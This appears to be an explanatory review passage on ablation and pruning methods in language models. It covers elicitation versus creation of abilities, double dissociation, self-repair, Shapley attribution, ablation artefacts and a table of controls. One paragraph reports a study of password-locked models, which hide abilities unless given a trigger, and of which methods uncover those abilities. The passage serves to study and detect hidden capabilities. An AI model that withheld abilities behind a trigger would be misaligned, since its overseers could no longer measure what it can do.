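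The researchers treat Minitron as only suggestive evidence, because it differs from their own models in how many layers it lost, how its developers chose them and what it learned from afterwards. The public version also lacks the later training in mathematics, code and instruction-following, after which its developers reported stronger results. With half its layers gone, the model may also have too few left to do arithmetic without writing out the steps, a limit that retraining would not fix.

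### Old ability or new learning

When a damaged model scores better after retraining, it may have regained access to an old ability or learned the ability anew, and the score alone doesn't show which. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls the first elicitation, which makes behaviour the model could already reach more likely, and the second creation, which widens the range of behaviour it can reach.

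Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether forgotten facts were destroyed or out of reach. They taught a model the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people, then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old facts fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained copies of the model on half of the old people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on that other half was close to 100% for copies taken at that early stage, and 96% for copies taken at the end of training on the new people. Knowing one invented person's birthday doesn't help to guess another's, so the model must have kept those facts all along.

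Further training caused this damage, not the removal of parts, but the same test would work on a pruned model. It would work much less well for reasoning, because practice on half of the GSM8K problems teaches methods that also solve the other half. A model could therefore do well on the second half without having kept any of its original reasoning ability.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can disappear and come back. In some of their experiments, a model lost its old facts while learning new ones, then recovered many of them through further training on the new facts alone. In their simplified model of memory, the internal state $h_a$ of every old fact moves in the same direction:

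$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

Here α measures how much all the facts have in common, and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Suppose the right answer to an old question scores 5 and the next-best answer in its group scores 3, while the answers to the new facts form a separate group whose highest score is 2. If the shift raises every score in that second group by 4, its top answer reaches 6 and replaces the right one. The right answer still has the highest score in its own group, so removing the shift restores it. Palit and colleagues also found a slower kind of forgetting, in which changes to individual facts accumulate. Undoing the common shift does not repair those changes.

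Some of the damage from pruning could be reversible, because losing a layer's average output also moves all the internal states in the same direction. Mean ablation would be an easy way to test this.

For reasoning, the amount of training needed is a more promising clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model learns from n training examples:

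$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

The loss $\ell_i$ is how badly the model predicts example i before training on it, in bits, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models each start with a loss of 3 bits, end at 0.5, and train on 100 examples. If the first model's loss drops to 0.5 after two examples, its losses sum to 55 bits and its EDL is 5. If the second model's loss falls steadily over all 100, its losses sum to about 175 bits and its EDL is about 125. Both models end up equally good, but the first needed very little information to get there, which suggests it already had most of the ability.

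The two cases should also differ in how the EDL per example changes as the training set grows. It falls from the start for an old ability but may rise at first for a new one. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model multiplication in a different notation beforehand made a multiplication task behave like the recovery of an old ability, and cut the information it required by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models and also finds that uncovering an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it, in many cases only a few bits from a single example.

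The number of parameters that have to change is another clue to whether an ability is destroyed or out of reach. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can achieve up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands achieves 95% of it.

The measure depends on the training method. A model may also use its first examples to learn the expected format of an answer, which looks like learning the task quickly, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

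Failing to uncover an ability is also weak evidence that it is missing. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to reveal certain abilities only after a password, so they knew the abilities were there. The paper's summary reports that fine-tuning was the best way to bring out the abilities without the password. Worked examples in the prompt did reasonably well, but steering the models' internal activity was not effective. A researcher who had tried only steering might have concluded that the models lacked the abilities.

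Nobody seems to have measured EDL in a pruned model. The improvement in Swahili after one worked example looks like an old ability returning, whereas retraining on 53,806 GSM8K solutions is enough to teach a model much that is new. A direct test would be to train two models of the same shape on the same problems, one pruned and one that had never learned mathematics. If the pruned model reached the same score with far fewer examples, much of its ability must have survived the removal.

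## What a loss proves about where an ability lies

Even when a removal has destroyed an ability for good, the ability need not have been located in the removed part. Qwen2.5-7B can't do mathematics without its first layer, but it can't write a coherent sentence without that layer either, and nobody would call it the seat of mathematics. The step from "removing X destroys Y" to "Y is located in X" combines three claims:

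- X is necessary for Y: the model can't do Y without X.
- X is sufficient for Y: the model can still do Y when X is intact and the other parts are disabled.
- X is specific to Y: X does little for other abilities.

Ablating a component and testing an ability shows only whether the component is necessary for that ability. To test whether it is sufficient, a researcher has to disable everything else, as Hanna and colleagues did when they looked for circuits. To test whether it is specific to that ability, the researcher has to ablate it and measure other abilities. If two components do the same job, each may be sufficient while neither is necessary. Layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B is necessary for accurate arithmetic but not specific to it, because the model also needs that layer to match brackets.

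Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brains. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces it to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who asked in 1955 what we can conclude when damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. Other areas might contribute to that ability, and the temporal lobes might also do other things. Teuber drew on Karl Lashley's experiments with rats. The rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only after injury to one region, the area striata. They lost the habit of running a maze after injury to that region or any other of equal size. A researcher who damaged only the area striata would have found it necessary for both habits, although the maze habit depended on how much cortex was left rather than which part.

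### When one task is harder

Lashley also found that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any place, seriously disturbed its running of a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived the loss of as much as 50%. Destroying 30% would therefore produce a dissociation between the mazes, but it would not show that a particular brain area handles complex mazes. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but cannot run, even though walking also needs the knee.

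The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called this pattern a resource artefact. Both tasks draw on the same resource, and when damage reduces that resource, the more demanding task fails first. In a language model, mathematics is an obvious candidate for the more demanding task.

A double dissociation is the standard remedy, but opposite results on two tasks don't by themselves show that the tasks depend on different resources. Suppose removal P leaves a model with 80% on summaries and 50% on mathematics, while removal Q leaves it with 10% on summaries and 30% on mathematics. The model scores higher on summaries than on mathematics after P and the reverse after Q, but Q harmed both tasks more than P did. A single resource would explain this if summaries withstand light damage and then collapse, while mathematics declines steadily.

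Shallice therefore also required a cross-over between the two removals. The model has to score higher on summaries after P than after Q, and higher on mathematics after Q than after P. In the example, the mathematics score after Q would have to exceed 50%. Damage to a single resource cannot produce that pattern, provided that more damage never improves a score. The neuron study by Han and colleagues meets this requirement for language and formal reasoning, since replacing each set of neurons harmed its own domain far more than replacing the other set did.

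### Double dissociations without modules

Passing Shallice's test rules out a single resource, but it does not prove that the network has separate modules. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, made this point with a small neural network that read words aloud. Two patients' reading scores had suggested separate systems for abstract and concrete words. Patient CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while patient PW read 13% and 67%.

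The network described in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for sounds, with layers of ten units in between, and it learned 40 words. Ten further "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and corrected approximate meanings. Removing connections from the letter units to the next layer mainly harmed performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed performance on concrete words.

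Concrete and abstract words shared both sets of connections in this network but relied on them to different degrees. Concrete words had many more features of meaning, so the clean-up units helped much more with them, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections. This difference produced the double dissociation.

Individual lesions were less consistent than these averages. According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either route in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. They tried to repeat this in a simpler network with only letter units and meaning units, and 80 words. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete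 words. When they damaged the connections among the meaning units, the copies did worse on concrete words in all but a few borderline cases.

Malharin and colleagues count the mixed result as a double dissociation from a single place. Their criterion is lenient, because it requires only one network on each side of the line, however small its gap between the two kinds of word. They acknowledge that the other result points towards some specialisation. Still, their mixed result is a good reason to distrust a pair of single lesions. If a researcher removes 1,000 neurons twice and gets opposite results, those results may only be two draws from the same distribution.

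### The replies from neuropsychology

Bullinaria thinks the disagreement about Plaut's network is mostly about terminology. Everyone agrees that the two damaged places contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, and the only open question is whether to call those places modules. He would prefer modellers to avoid the term "module".

He also warns that small networks can produce dissociations by accident. When a network has few units, a single unit may contribute so much that it acts as a module. He found that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units for its task to avoid this. This is presumably less of a problem in large language models, although a researcher who removes five attention heads is again working with very few units.

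Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that large networks without modules show only single dissociations. In a later chapter, Bullinaria reported an exception. He trained a network on many regular items and a few irregular ones, and presented the irregular ones more often. Regularity and frequency both make items easier to learn and more resistant to damage. He obtained a full cross-over double dissociation without any modules by carefully balancing the two and applying different kinds and amounts of damage. This balance may be less artificial than it sounds, because irregular words tend to survive in a language only if people use them often. Tests for language models also differ in how regular the task is and how often similar text occurred in training, and hardly anyone controls for these differences.

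Davies replies more generally that neuropsychologists use a double dissociation as scientists use any other evidence, to choose the best available explanation, and that it was never meant to be a proof. In one of his examples, a patient called HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory, while another, KF, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The dominant theory of the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. KF's case was strong evidence against that theory, even though it was not a logical proof.

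Davies also lists explanations that don't involve separate modules for the two tasks. Both tasks may use the same two components but rely on them to different degrees, much as in Plaut's network. Or the function may be spread over a continuous map. Two patients who are blind in different parts of the visual field show a double dissociation, but the brain has no separate module for each part. Chater concludes that, as a general principle, double dissociation can't reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that each case has to be judged on its merits.

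A double dissociation in a language model is evidence for separate components to the extent that the researcher has made other explanations unlikely. A researcher can do more to make them unlikely than a neuropsychologist can, because the researcher can repeat a lesion hundreds of times in the same network.

### Removing transistors from a games console

Researchers can test methods for locating functions on a machine that engineers already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated the processor of an early Atari games console as if it were a brain. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

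Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some of the 385 were necessary for only one game, but Jonas and Kording call the apparent finding of Donkey Kong transistors "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and one looks specific to Donkey Kong if the other two games happen to run without it. A fourth game might need it too. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two form a double dissociation with a cross-over, even though the chip has no module for either game.

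Researchers can make the same mistake with a trained network. A part that performs a general operation will look specific to mathematics if only the mathematics test requires that operation.

In other ways the chip is a poor model of a trained network. Its designers did not build it for Donkey Kong, and it reads the game's instructions from a separate memory. Training adjusts a language model's own weights on text that includes sums and proofs, so the model could develop parts that specialise in them. The chip also has little backup. Disabling any one of 44% of its transistors stops every game from starting, whereas a language model rarely depends on a single neuron. And a game either starts or doesn't, while a model's scores can fall by different amounts on different tasks. The experiment shows that a specific loss can occur without a specialised part, but it doesn't show that trained networks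 lack specialised parts.

Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Shrestha and colleagues came closer to this by testing single-digit arithmetic.

The size of the removed part also matters. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about methods in brain research, describes a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out the few whose only fault is in the video output and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, though this doesn't explain how the card works. She could find the right place by comparing damage because a video card is a real unit with one job. Nobody knows yet whether the natural units of a language model are layers, heads, neurons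 or directions in the residual stream.

### How later parts compensate

Neuropsychologists usually assume that the undamaged parts of a mind keep working much as they did before. Researchers can check this assumption in language models, where it is often false.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the most probable next token. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all the later layers react. In a 7-billion-parameter model that completed factual statements, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also deprive later layers of information they need.

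Later layers were making up for the loss. In the examples, ablating one attention layer made another, such as layer 20, contribute much more to the answer. Some later feed-forward parts normally lower the answer's score, and they lowered it by less once the ablation had already reduced it. The model's developers trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training, so it had not been trained to work with missing parts.

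Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score. Ablating it removes that 0.5, but the final score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has restored more than half of the loss.

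Researchers have found self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed one, in models of several families and sizes, mainly when the removed component is an attention head in a later layer. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the removed head's contribution, so that removing a helpful head raised the score of the correct token. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by adding a fixed percentage to every measured loss.

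Part of the compensation, or self-repair, comes from heads that normally suppress an answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined GPT-2 on the sentence in which Mary gives an apple to John. Three heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablate them, two heads that normally suppress the copied name have less to suppress, and their weaker suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair. Other heads that had contributed little begin to support the right name.

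*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a kind of compensation in undamaged models by comparing what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, while layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

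When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its reversal roughly in proportion. Suppose a layer writes 5.0 along some direction and the next layer removes 2.0. Deleting the first layer then changes the stream by only 3.0, because the next layer no longer has anything to reverse. The damage therefore reflects the combined effect of the two layers more than the effect of the deleted layer alone.

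In Llama-3.1-8B, numbers, dates and punctuation received the most corrections. Newline characters received 12.4 on average, and the word "sustainability" received 7.6. Deleting a layer may therefore disturb more of these interactions in a calculation than in ordinary prose. This could contribute to the losses in arithmetic, but nobody has tested the idea.

### Dividing the credit between parts

Removing parts one at a time can fail to reveal a cause when another part can do the same job. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems with parts A and B both intact, 90% with either one alone, and 10% with neither. A researcher who removed only one part at a time would see no change and conclude that the ability lies elsewhere, although it depends on having at least one of them. Salomone and colleagues cite a warning that ablation has low recall when parts are redundant, meaning that it misses many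 of the parts that contribute.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a group among its members, handles this case better. It adds the parts back in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when it arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here n is the number of parts, S is a set of parts that doesn't include part i, and v(S) is the model's accuracy when only the parts in S are working. If A is added first, it raises accuracy from 10% to 90%, a gain of 80 points, and B then adds nothing. If B is added first, B gains the 80 points and A adds nothing. Each part's average gain is therefore 40 points, and the two averages add up to the full 80.

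But the same 40 points can describe a very different model. Suppose that accuracy is 90% with both parts and 10% whenever either is missing. Now the part that arrives first adds nothing and the part that arrives second adds 80, so the Shapley values are again 40 each. Single removals would cost 80 points for either part. Someone who reported only the Shapley values could not tell a pair of substitutes from a pair that has to work together. The interaction between them can:

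$$v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

It is −80 for the substitutes and +80 for the pair that has to cooperate.

A model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion possible subsets of layers, which is too many to test, so researchers can only sample some of the orders in which layers could be removed. Many of those subsets also leave out most of the network, and a model missing 20 of its layers may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. A compromise that takes less computation is to remove small groups of suspected parts together, as in the experiment that removed five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B at once.

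### Damage from the removal itself

Every removal puts the later layers in a situation that training didn't prepare them for, so some of the measured effect comes from the method. Rushing and Nanda traced one such effect to the rescaling that a transformer applies before its final scores. The rescaling divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. If an ablation makes the stream shorter, the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains in the stream grows. For a head in the last layer, with no other part left to react, the change in the correct token's score is

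$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the original score was 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The formula gives a change of 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the head's contribution, even though no other part has replaced it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

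The size of this effect depends on what replaces the removed component's output. Researchers tested one head of a small model on the tokens where it contributed most. Zero ablation shortened the residual stream on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and replacement ablation on 90.66%. For another head, in the last attention layer, zeroing could raise the correct token's score even though the head was contributing to it. A researcher who saw only that result might conclude that the head was harmful.

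Substitutes can also exaggerate a part's importance. Han and colleagues' misleading replacement values harmed formal reasoning about five times as much as zeros did. For the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, zero and mean ablation caused similar losses. When different substitutes cause similar losses, the loss is much more likely to come from the missing part.

Whole layers raise the same problem in another form. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, a paper first called *Layer Equivalence Is Not a Property of Layers Alone*, distinguishes four ways to test whether a layer is redundant:

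- Replacement copies another layer's weights into its place.
- Interchange swaps two layers, so that both still run but in each other's positions.
- Deletion skips the layer.
- Averaging merges the weights of two layers.

Garcia measured how far replacement and interchange each moved the model's predictions from those of the intact model. Replacement always moved them at least as far as interchange did, which makes sense because interchange leaves both layers running. In GPT-2 Medium, the two tests largely agreed about which layers were similar. In Qwen3-8B, they ranked the layers differently, and deleting layers chosen using the interchange test did several times less damage than deleting layers chosen using the replacement test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of test made no difference to the damage. The gap between the two measures grew during training in two smaller models.

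A layer can look redundant by one test and important by another. Averaging two layers was the harshest test, and could ruin a model's predictions even when swapping them changed little. Garcia measured the damage from deletion by how well the model predicted Wikipedia text, so the results don't show which layers are redundant for reasoning.

Two other papers from 2026 support the general point. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* compared seven ways of searching for removable layers in three model families. Which layers appeared removable depended on what the search was designed to preserve, and the paper suggests that no universal ranking of layers may exist. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues) found that cosine similarity poorly predicts how much deleting a layer will harm a model. Gromov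 and colleagues' angular distance is calculated from cosine similarity, so it is a weak basis for concluding that a deep layer does little.

### Controls that make a claim of location credible

No single experiment rules out all of these errors, but each has a fairly direct remedy.

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Remove equally many random parts, and repeat this often | Mistaking general damage for the loss of one ability |
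| Test other abilities with similar difficulty and answer length | Mistaking the most fragile task for the one the part serves |
| Find a second removal that produces a cross-over | Mistaking two amounts of damage to one resource for two components |
| Compare zero, mean and replacement ablation | Blaming the part for harm done by the substitute |
| Remove suspected parts together as well as singly | Dismissing a part because another took over |
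| Keep the part and disable the rest | Mistaking one necessary link for the whole mechanism |
| Choose the parts, tests and thresholds in advance | Adjusting the definition until a module appears |
| Repeat the test on new texts and with both kinds of scoring | Mistaking a quirk of one test for a feature of the model |
| Retrain the damaged model briefly | Mistaking an ability that is out of reach for one that is gone |
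| Try the method on systems with a known structure | Trusting a method that finds modules everywhere or nowhere |

Random controls are common, but they often use too few draws to settle a close case. Salomone and colleagues estimated theirs from about ten random draws, and they describe the result as a band of noise rather than a proper significance test. The band is enough to judge the Arabic experts of Command A+, because their effect was almost three times its upper edge.

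In the same study, Salomone and colleagues repeated the tests on new texts from Wikipedia. Without those texts, they might have reported a clearly separate Spanish module.

Tests on systems with a known structure are the rarest of these controls. Salomone and colleagues had a positive control, the Qwen model with a known division between languages and tasks. They had no negative control, which would be a system without modules, where the method should find none. The model that AlKhamissi and colleagues trained with a separate logic expert would also work as a positive control, because its developers know where they put the logic. A network like Plaut's could serve as the negative control if it were large enough to avoid the chance effects found in small networks.
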